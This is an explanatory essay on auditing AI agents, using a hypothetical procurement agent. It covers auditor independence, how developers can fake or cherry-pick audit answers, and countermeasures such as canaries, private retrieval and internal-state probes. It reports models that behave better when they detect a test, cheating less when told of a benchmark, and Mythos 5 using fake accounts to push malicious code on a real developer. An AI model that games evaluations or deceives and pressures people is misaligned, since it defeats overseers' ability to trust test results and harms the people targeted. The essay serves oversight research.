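Suppose the procurement agent's developer hires an outside firm, which re-reads the invoices with another vendor's model and relies on the developer's ordinary logs. The audit gets a 2 for how the firm was appointed, a 2 for the model and a 1 for the logs, so its overall grade is 1, the lowest of the three. If a regulator appointed the firm instead, the first grade would rise to 3, but the overall grade would stay at 1. The firm would need better logs to raise the overall grade.

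If the developer refuses to say which model its agent uses, the second grade cannot exceed 1. The protocol also requires a named person with the authority to withhold the final opinion to be the one who gives it, however much of the work AI systems do. The same questions apply to an AI agent that audits people's work, such as a model checking invoices that its own model family drafted.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's grade for control is too high in one case. They give the top grade to an audit by a notified body under the EU AI Act, but a provider of a high-risk system can normally choose its notified body and pays the fees, which is a 2 by the scale's own wording.

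### Why a second opinion may add little

The second column matters because two reviewers who make the same mistakes are worth little more than one. Let p_A be the probability that the agent misses a fault, p_B the probability that the auditor misses it, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

Pr(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)]

Suppose the procurement agent misses 20% of duplicate invoices, and so does the model that audits it. If their mistakes are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of duplicates, so the auditor catches 80% of the agent's misses. If ρ is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, so the auditor catches only 40% of the agent's misses, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

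Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If every pair among n auditors has correlation ρ, together they are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. At ρ = 0.5, three auditors are worth 1.5, nine are worth 1.8, and no number is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine language models from seven families acted as judges and carried about two independent votes between them. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44, so even buying models from different companies may leave much of the problem in place. Those models were scoring text, though, and nobody has shown that the figure is the same for audits.

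METR may have run into this problem at OpenAI, where its reviewing agents used the same model as some of the agents under investigation and often adopted their point of view.

### What the 5.9% figure means

Ghanem and Al-Bander evaluate the protocol quantitatively using a model of a procurement-controls agent. In the ordinary internal audit they model, a second agent from the same model family re-checks the work using the provider's logs, and a human team reports the findings. This audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect.

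The figure is calculated from assumptions, and no one has measured it in a real audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the agent and the auditing agent each miss 10% of faults and that 90% of these misses have a shared cause, so the auditing agent catches 9.9% of what the first agent missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what its auditing agent catches, which reduces the 9.9% to 5.9%. With other plausible values for the shared causes and the reporting rate, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model leaves out faults that human auditors would find on their own, so it poorly describes a good internal audit team.

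The same model gives these results for other kinds of audit:

| Audit | Grades for control, shared parts and evidence | Hidden instruction in a supplier's note | Log rewritten by an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 90% |
| Internal team, different models, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% |
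| Outside firm, different models, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% |

Taken at face value, the table suggests that a company should change the auditor's model and evidence before considering who pays. The zero in the top row is the firmest result, because an auditor cannot detect a rewritten log by reading it. The comparison between internal teams and outside firms is much weaker because it depends on assumed reporting rates of 60% for an internal team, 90% for a firm that the audited company pays, and 100% for an auditor that a third party appoints.

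The Gujarat experiment suggests that a 90% reporting rate can be far too high. Auditors paid by the plants reported only about 35 of every 100 readings over the limit. At 35%, the outside firm in the bottom row would catch and report about 30% of hidden instructions instead of 77.3%. AI auditors may well be more honest than Gujarat's were, but the model cannot show that payment is a minor issue, because the 90% figure already assumes that it is.

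### A record must state what it covers

High grades can still mislead if the evidence is incomplete. Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a company that provides verification services, applied the protocol to his company's own records of 3,413 public web addresses. He had to exclude 82 of them because the software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, it had stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of such a file would be correct and would reveal any later tampering, but it would cover only the beginning of the page.

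Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require every important record to include a statement of whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. If a record lacks this statement, an auditor may use it only to draw conclusions about the part that was observed. The report must also give the share of important records that include the statement. For the procurement agent, even a perfectly sealed log of 50,000 payments would need a statement of whether it included payments from a backup server or from the manufacturer's foreign subsidiaries. The rule makes gaps visible when people describe their records honestly, but it does not detect a developer who leaves out the foreign subsidiaries and claims that the log is complete.

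### The replication and its criticisms

Taiko Toeda of MOBIUS, a company in Tokyo, reproduced the calculations from the public code and wrote a comment, *Declared Parameters, Ordinal Grades* (2026). Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an October 2026 draft of the comment and have revised their claims in response.

The most important correction is to their argument that adding auditors from the same model family soon stops helping. In their model, some faults escape every such auditor, so even an unlimited panel would miss them. They had estimated these faults at 4.6% of the total for the correlation in Kohli's study, but Toeda showed that the same data fit any figure from zero to 4.6%. If faults merely vary in difficulty, a panel of nine might miss 0.94% of them instead of 4.64%. Data on pairs of auditors cannot show which explanation is right, because the two give identical results for one or two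 auditors and differ only for three or more. The advice to use a different model is still sensible, but the advantage over a larger panel could be small.

Another weakness, which the comment's title points to, is that a grade of 2 is better than a grade of 1, but nothing ensures that a 2 for control is worth as much as a 2 for evidence. In the model, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch and report between 0% and 51.6% of the kind of fault they handle worst. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that a high-risk system should have at least a 2 in every column. An audit that just meets this standard scores 45.8%, which is less than the internal team in the third row of the table, even though that team fails the standard. Ghanem and Al-Bander now describe their minimum grades as placeholders.

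Taking the lowest grade is still better than taking the average. Across all 64 possible combinations, the average overrated the audit 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Multiplying the three grades overrated it even less often but underrated it more. Readers should therefore ask for all three grades, since the overall grade doesn't show which of them is weak. Researchers still need to test the protocol itself by planting known faults in agents and counting how many each kind of auditor finds.

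### Remedies and what they cost

With pooled fees, an administrator collects money from developers and pays the auditors, so no developer can withhold payment from a critical auditor or offer more to a friendly one. A small developer could pass the cost on to its customers. Brundage and colleagues put the low end of their estimate for the most limited type of audit at $300,000, which 200 customers could cover by paying $1,500 each. The fees must be high enough to pay for honest work. Gujarat's pool paid nearly twice the market price because the market price was too low for that. A flat fee is also harder to set for AI agents because they differ more than textile plants do. If developers ran the pool through an industry body, they could regain as a group the influence over auditors that each had given up.

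Random assignment prevents developers from choosing a lenient auditor, but it requires enough auditors to choose from. A draw among three firms changes little, and the selected firm may lack the expertise the audit needs, such as knowledge of payment systems. An administrator could instead draw from a shortlist of firms with the right skills. The developer would also have to show its secrets to a firm it had not picked. It might reasonably ask for a veto on security grounds, but if it could veto four of the five firms on a shortlist, it would be choosing its auditor again. Running sensitive tests in an enclave would weaken the case for a veto.

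Rotating auditors is the most familiar remedy and probably the weakest by itself. Gujarat already limited a firm to three years at one plant, but its audits were still unreliable because the firm's next client would also be a plant that could choose its auditor. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for financial auditors, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Each new auditor also has to learn the client's systems. If that takes six weeks at an AI developer, yearly rotation uses up six weeks a year and rotation every three years averages two. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have a lot to learn about a client. Longer terms would also limit how many outsiders learn an AI developer's secrets.

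Re-audits deter false reports even when few auditors face one. If a second team repeated one in five audits at $500,000 each, the average cost would be $100,000 per developer. Repeating only a tenth of the tests in those audits might reduce that to $10,000. The developer would have to keep the audited version of the agent available and give the second team the same access as the first. The second team would also have to allow for chance, since an agent's behavior varies between trials. If the first auditor found no overspends and the second team found one in 1,000 trials, the difference could be due to chance, but 30 would need an explanation.

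Duflo and colleagues estimate that their whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. No comparable estimate exists for AI, where the audits and the possible harms are much larger. None of the state laws passed in 2026 takes the choice of auditor away from the developer, so even in Illinois an auditor can hope the developer will rehire it.

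Paying auditors from a pooled fee, drawing them at random from a shortlist and occasionally repeating their audits would copy most of the Gujarat reform, and would suit an audit of the procurement agent's spending limit. In audits for leaks and favouritism, the body that appoints the auditor would also have to write the questions and receive the report. Otherwise, even if the developer did not choose the auditor, it could limit the audit to questions with favourable answers and decide afterwards whether anyone else should see the results.

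## Can the developer or the agent show the auditor something different?

A developer can mislead even an auditor that it neither chose nor pays. The developer usually runs the interface the auditor uses to reach the agent, so it can see the auditor's questions and decide what to send back. The auditor may then honestly report every answer but describe a different agent from the one customers use.

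Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made its platforms look cleaner to regulators without faking any answers. In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam ads on the two platforms, and Meta feared they would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. The regulators used the Ad Library, a public database of Meta's ads that can be searched by keyword, to judge Meta's progress. Reuters reconstructed Meta's response from internal documents, and Carrier Management (2025) published the Reuters investigation on 31 December 2025.

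Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of the investigation, explains that Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from the platforms. Within a few months, they searched for four days in a row without finding one. The documents describe the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Meta then drew up keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for".

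Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that there is nothing misleading about removing scam ads. He said Meta had removed the ads from its systems as well as from the search results, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. User reports of scams had also fallen by 50% in a year.

The deletions made the regulators' searches useless as a sample, though Stone is right that every deletion protected somebody. Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' keywords find 500. If Meta deletes those 500, the searches find nothing, yet 95% of the scams are still running. The fall in user reports is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the regulators' keywords, though it comes from Meta's own count and may have other causes.

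### How few answers a developer has to alter

A developer willing to falsify answers can do so with very little effort. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated how little effort this takes for a common fairness test. The auditor measures the share of favourable decisions in each of two groups, and the system passes if the difference between them is no larger than a tolerance, ε.

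Each altered decision changes the rate in only one group. In a group of 200, it changes the rate by 1/200, or 0.005, and it has a bigger effect in a smaller group. If the true gap is d and the smaller group has n_min members, the developer therefore has to alter at least

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

decisions, rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose an auditor tests the procurement agent for favouritism with 400 invoices, half from the developer's business partners and half from other suppliers. The agent approves 93% of the partners' invoices and 87% of the others. This gap of 0.06 exceeds the tolerance of 0.05 by 0.01, which the developer can hide by altering 0.01 × 200 = 2 decisions. If only 40 of the invoices came from partners, altering one decision would be enough. Even an excess of 0.10 would take only 20 altered decisions with equal groups, or four with 40 partner invoices.

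An auditor can set a trap for such a developer with canaries, which are test items whose true answers the auditor already knows. It might have bought the agent as an ordinary customer and recorded how it handled certain invoices. If the developer alters the answer to one of these, the auditor will notice. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching a developer that alters m of n answers, when the auditor has k canaries, as

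1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here q is the probability that the developer can't tell a canary from any other question, and so doesn't know to leave it alone. With 20 canaries that the developer can't recognise (q = 1) and two altered answers out of 400, the chance that at least one canary is altered is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. If the developer can spot a fifth of the canaries (q = 0.8), the chance drops to 7.7%.

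Adding canaries improves the odds of detection, but too slowly to be practical. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of two altered answers, the auditor would need to know the true answers to 311 of the 400 questions already, which would leave little need for the audit. Detection is easier when the developer has to alter more answers. With 20 altered, the same 20 canaries would catch at least one 64% of the time.

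### Hiding which questions count

Godinot and colleagues propose to make small lies riskier by hiding which questions will decide the result. Their protocol, R2esPIR, would work like this for the procurement agent:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 invoices instead of 400. Either side can propose invoices, and the other can ask for changes so that the set resembles the agent's real work.
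2. The developer runs the agent on all 2,000 and puts the decisions in a table. It sends the auditor a short digest that fixes the table without revealing what is in it.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the invoices at random and makes sure that its canaries are among them.
4. The auditor looks up those 400 decisions by private information retrieval, which prevents the developer from learning which entries it read. A cryptographic proof confirms that the answers came from the table the developer fixed in step 2.
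5. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 decisions and passes or fails the agent.

The private lookup relies on a kind of encryption that lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. Suppose the table holds five decisions, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 and sends them to the developer's computer. The computer multiplies each by the decision in the same position and adds the results, which gives 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Only the auditor can decrypt this total. Because the computer did the same work on every entry, the developer cannot tell which one the auditor wanted.

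The lookups are fast enough to be practical. One lookup took about a millisecond with a 128-kilobyte table, which has room for about a million yes-or-no decisions, and 3.6 seconds with an eight-gigabyte table. The developer bears the larger expense of running the agent on 2,000 invoices to get 400 usable answers.

### How much harder lying becomes

In an ordinary audit the developer can alter exactly the answers that matter. Under R2esPIR it has to make the whole candidate set look fair, with some margin in case the auditor's random selection looks worse than the rest. Godinot and colleagues prove that a developer will pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it alters

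(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × N_min

answers, where d is now the gap in the candidate set, N_min is the size of the smaller group in that set, and n_min is the size of the smaller group in the auditor's selection. This assumes that enough of a gap exists to remove.

For the procurement agent, with 1,000 candidate invoices from each group, 200 of each in the selection and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 220 alterations instead of two. Godinot and colleagues treat this as the minimum a cheating developer must make, but the theorem shows only that this many are enough. In this example, the developer could give both groups an approval rate of 93% by changing only 60 decisions on the other suppliers' invoices from "hold" to "pay". The auditor's random selection would then show a gap above 0.05 in only about one audit in 40.

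The protection is weaker than the formula suggests, but still worth having. With 60 of 2,000 answers altered, 20 perfect canaries would expose the developer 46% of the time, compared with 9.5% in the ordinary audit. If the developer altered only 10 answers, its risk of exposure would stay at 9.5%, but it would fail the audit about half the time.

Godinot and colleagues also estimated the effect with classifiers that they trained on three real datasets. They compared seven pairs of groups and assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of the gap. The table below shows three of the comparisons, with 50 canaries that each have an 80% chance of escaping notice:

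| Decision and groups | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, R2esPIR | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, R2esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Predicting credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Detecting hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

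The chance of catching the provider often roughly doubled, but this depends on an assumption about what the provider would do. In all seven comparisons, the theorem's safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the provider would have needed a gap below zero. Godinot and colleagues instead counted the alterations needed to remove the gap completely. This takes twice the share of alterations needed to halve the gap, which accounts for the doubling. A provider willing to take a slightly larger risk of failing could alter fewer answers and be harder to catch.

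In the hate speech data, the gap was small to begin with and the smaller group made up only 8% of the data, so the provider could hide the unfairness with very few changes. This made 50 canaries almost useless. Godinot and colleagues therefore recommend balanced groups. They also warn that passing means little if the candidate set doesn't resemble what the system handles in practice.

### From classifiers to agents

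R2esPIR can work with any type of model, and Godinot and colleagues expect it to extend to other measures of fairness and to decisions with more than two outcomes. They tested it only on yes-or-no classifiers and do not discuss agents.

A test for favouritism would transfer fairly easily, since the procurement agent either pays or holds each invoice. A test for leaks would be harder to transfer, because an agent may reveal a price only after several messages from a supplier who reacts to what it says, and the developer cannot fill in a table of answers to that conversation in advance. The developer could run 2,000 simulated conversations and store a 1 for each leak, but it would be grading itself, and the auditor would have to retrieve the full transcripts to check.

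The protocol also adds little when faults are rare and none are tolerated. If the agent exceeded its spending limit once in 400 trials, the developer would need to alter one answer to hide the fault. If it did so five times in 2,000 trials, the developer would need to alter five, the same share. With twenty canaries, the auditor would detect the changes about 5% of the time in both cases.

Canaries are less reliable with agents, because an agent may decide differently when it sees the same invoice again. If an honest developer's agent repeats its earlier decision 98% of the time, it would produce at least one mismatch among 20 canaries in about a third of audits, so the auditor could not treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating. The auditor would have to run each canary many times beforehand and look for a pattern.

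Finally, the developer sees all 2,000 invoices and can train later versions on them. R2esPIR hides which questions the auditor chooses for one audit, but the mutual privacy that Bucknall and colleagues want would keep the questions themselves secret.

### Whether more access exposes a false answer

Without canaries, an auditor who sees only the final decisions cannot directly tell a false answer from a true one. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested whether more access to the model would help, and whether more questions or more computing power could replace that access.

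In the experiment on false answers, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers, each on its own synthetic data. A simulated developer sometimes ran a different input from the one the auditor had sent and passed off the result as the answer. It picked the most similar input that led to the opposite decision with about the same confidence. For example, if the auditor sent a partner's invoice that the procurement agent would pay, the developer might instead run a nearly identical one that the agent would hold.

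Goyal and colleagues then trained a second neural network, called a probe, to tell honest answers from false ones at five levels of access. At the lowest level, the probe received only the decision. The next level added the raw score behind the decision, and the remaining levels added the model's three hidden layers one at a time, starting closest to the output. They measured success as the chance that the probe scored a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

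With decisions alone, the probe scored about 0.50 no matter how many questions it had. Adding the raw score raised the average by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69. The first layer probably helped because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard, which makes it easier to detect an answer that belongs to a different question.

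Goyal and colleagues carried out two similar experiments, one on measuring unfairness and one on detecting lies by language models. More access had a different value in each:

| Task | Models | What more access added | What more data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes |
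| Spot an answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helped up to about 100 questions per model, but only with more than the decision |
| Spot a language model's lie | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | First available hidden layer added 0.13; each further one added 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

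An auditor measuring unfairness should ask to put more questions to the model if the answers can be trusted, because unfairness is measured as the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If the auditor suspects the answers, it needs to see inside the model. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, since a company that refuses one may be able to offer more of another.

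A score of 0.69 is still too low to accuse a developer on the basis of one answer, and the models in that experiment took only five numbers as input. The simulated developer also passed on genuine internal data from the input it had actually used. A real developer could invent that data too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a decision, because the data from several layers would have to be consistent, but they did not test whether it is.

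The lie detector has a different weakness, which is that it works much less well on kinds of lies it was not trained to detect. Given 3,000 examples and access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.98 on lies that the models had been instructed to tell. With the fullest access it scored 0.99 on those lies but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds. In one of the new kinds, a model chooses a different answer from its usual one when it suspects harmful intent, and for two of the models the detector did no better than guessing. More examples often made the detector worse on new kinds of lies, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the instruction to lie. An auditor who used such a detector on the procurement agent would need evidence that it worked on the lies a procurement agent might tell.

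### Whether customers get the model they were promised

A developer can also answer the whole audit with a fairer or more careful model than the one it sells. Private retrieval would not expose this, because every entry in the table would come from the substitute. The change may not be deliberate. Godinot and colleagues recall that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, so the researchers were no longer studying the system they started with.

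Buyers run the same risk when they pay for a named model through an API, the connection that lets one program use another. The seller can save money by substituting a smaller model or a compressed copy. A buyer can check for this if it has a trustworthy reference to compare with. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy that the buyer runs on its own machines.

Suppose the named model approves a certain borderline invoice 70% of the time and a cheaper model approves it 50% of the time. The buyer submits the invoice 100 times and suspects a swap if it gets 60 or fewer approvals. This test will wrongly flag an honest seller about 2% of the time and miss the cheaper model about 2% of the time. But if the seller uses the cheaper model for one request in ten, the approval rate falls only to 68%, and the buyer would need about 9,000 submissions to keep both error rates at about 2%.

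A difference between the seller's answers and the reference does not prove fraud, because a new system instruction, a less precise copy of the model or different chips can also change what a model writes. FlashProve's whole-number copies, for example, do not always choose the same next token as the original models. If the comparison shows a difference, the buyer still has to find out what changed and whether it affects the claims that matter.

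Because nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model to compare against, an auditor can buy the procurement agent under another name and send the same invoices through that account and through the auditor's interface. If the approval rates differ by more than chance would explain, the developer is treating the auditor differently. This test requires no internal access, but it fails if the developer recognises the invoices or identifies the buyer. It also doesn't cover versions adapted for particular customers. Stronger evidence must link each answer to the audited model, through either an enclave's signed record or a proof tied to a published commitment.

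### When the agent recognises the test

Even if the developer passes on every question and answer unchanged, the agent may behave differently because it suspects a test. Researchers call an agent's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), which tests models before release, is one of the bodies that have looked for it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

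The institute found that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research.

In the worst case, an agent's awareness of being tested would greatly weaken a good result. When the procurement agent stays within its spending limit in 1,000 independent trials, an auditor can normally be 95% confident that it overspends less than 0.3% of the time. But if the agent recognised 960 of the trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 40 would show how it normally behaves, and 40 clean trials are consistent with overspending up to 7% of the time.

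The 96% figure doesn't establish that anything like this happened. A model can consider whether it is in a test and decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave no differently. The figure also comes from a single test, and another test might look more or less artificial to the model.

Anthropic's own measurement is more closely tied to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Anthropic models. This suggests that awareness often influences what the model does, but cheema objects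 that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether it makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Internal evidence is useful here because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier model, Mythos 5, had significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always put it into words. An auditor who only counts remarks about testing in the model's reasoning may therefore underestimate how often it suspects a test.

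*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat, then repeated it with one extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, the share of attempts in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%, a difference that could be due to chance.

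Since only the one line changed, the result is good evidence that telling Fable 5.2 about a test can improve its behaviour. But it comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. It doesn't show how often the model concludes that it is being tested without being told. Without the extra line, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in a third of attempts, so a test can still detect misbehaviour.

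### What an auditor can still conclude

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative even if the model says it thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 attacked people outside the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

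*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A stated belief that a target is simulated may therefore be an excuse, and in July the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

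Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In an earlier study, AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Both would produce the same good score, but only better training would make the model safer to use.

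Auditors can try to separate these explanations by running the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. If the agent behaves equally well both times, its good behaviour is less likely to come from knowing it is being tested, although an agent that recognises both versions as tests would also behave equally well in both.

Auditors can also look at more than the final version of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons why testing only that version is inadequate. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. They could then see how a model behaves in the company's everyday work, where there is no test for it to recognise. Apollo has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, so it would gain from the proposal.

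For the procurement agent, the manufacturer could mix the auditor's test invoices with its ordinary ones. The auditor could base the tests on real past invoices to make them hard for the developer or the agent to pick out, and the manufacturer's payment system could block any payments on them. If ten of the 1,000 invoices each week were tests, the auditor would have about 500 results in a year. It could also compare the agent's decisions on the tests with those on similar real invoices. A clear difference would suggest that the developer or the agent had recognized the tests.

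If the payment system enforces the spending limit, the auditor can test it by sending an oversized transfer directly to the payment system and confirming that no money moves. The result doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour or on whether it thinks anyone is watching.

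## How long does a certificate stay true of an agent that changes?

Even if an auditor examines the real agent and reports honestly, the developer may replace the agent's model a week later. Some people would certify only a fixed version, so the certificate would not cover the new one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent that a bank deploys a signed profile of what it may do and how it is contained. The profile covers one configuration, including the model version, the tools, the credentials and any other agents the agent works with. It lapses on a set date or when a listed change occurs, whichever comes first. Testers can disprove a claim about a fixed configuration more easily than a general promise that an agent is reliable.

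Others think a certificate for an agent means little without continuous checking. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) calls continuous re-certification a "structural requirement", because evidence loses its value as models, users and markets change. It suggests that a stable classifier might justify confidence for years, while an agent in a shifting market might need a new certificate within weeks. Evidence can lapse even when the agent stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests under assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption makes those tests irrelevant.

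The two positions are closer than they sound. A profile that lapses after a listed change already allows for change, and *R-BED* (2026), a framework for continuous assurance, does not require rerunning every test continuously. The remaining dispute is over how to handle changes that nobody lists or notices, and how much testing each new version needs.

### What can change

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, lists updates to models, prompts, retrieval sources, tools and the software that coordinates them. Shajari adds memory, learned skills and subagents. The table applies such changes to the procurement agent, assuming the payment system blocks any single payment above the limit.

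| Change | Example | No payment above the limit | No leaks of supplier data | No favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider switches to a newer version | Still holds | Untested | Untested |
| Instructions | A new line says to pay "strategic" suppliers first | Still holds | Mostly holds | Untested |
| Tools | The agent gets a company credit card | Untested, because the card bypasses the payment system | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |
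| Permissions | The agent can now read the contracts folder | Still holds | Untested | Untested, because contracts show who the partners are |
| Memory | The agent has stored six months of prices and notes on suppliers | Still holds | Untested | Untested |
| Users | A foreign subsidiary starts using the agent in another language | Holds if the subsidiary uses the same payment system | Untested | Untested |
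| Other agents | Suppliers' own agents start negotiating with it | Still holds | Untested | Untested |

The claim about the spending limit stays true through most of these changes because a separate system enforces the limit. The other two claims depend on how the model behaves, so almost any change can undermine them. A certificate would be more useful if it stated what each claim depends on, because the buyer could then tell which claims an update affected.

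Memory is the hardest case for certifying a fixed version of an agent. If the agent stores a note after every invoice, the exact configuration the auditor tested no longer exists after the first invoice.

### How little a clean test shows

Even for an agent that never changes, passing every test says less than people tend to assume. If the agent fails on a fraction p of tasks, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. After n clean tests, an auditor can be 95% confident that p is below the value that solves

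(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n this value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. If the procurement agent handles 10,000 invoices a day across all its customers, a 1% rate would mean 100 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but 300 tests can't show that. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rate by volume, and adds that the total depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

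The auditor needs about 30,000 clean tests to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, and that bound would still allow one failure a day. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts, the size of one popular benchmark, without a harmful answer. For harms that occur 1% of the time, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass to about 5%, so Kaur does not dismiss such benchmarks.

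Strictly speaking, each update sets n back to zero. A developer that updated the agent every month would need 360,000 tests a year to maintain a bound of 1 in 10,000, unless it could show that the old results still applied.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and they seldom are. If an auditor writes 25 versions of the same invoice, the agent will probably handle most of them alike. The correction for auditors who make the same mistakes also applies to related tests. Suppose the 300 test invoices come from 12 invented suppliers, 25 from each, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Each group is worth 25 / (1 + 24 × 0.1), or about 7.4, independent tests. All 300 are worth about 88, so the bound rises from 1% to 3.4%, or 340 failures a day. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate, but the effect can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery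 in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 answers to 350 repeated prompts and found that they were worth about 1,716 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, many questions came from the same rules, which reduced the effective number of questions about fortyfold, to roughly 130.

Unrepresentative tests are worse, because passing them may put no upper limit on the failure rate in use. If every test invoice is typed and 30% of real ones are scanned, the agent could mishandle every scanned invoice and still pass. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. The real questions came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison does not show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

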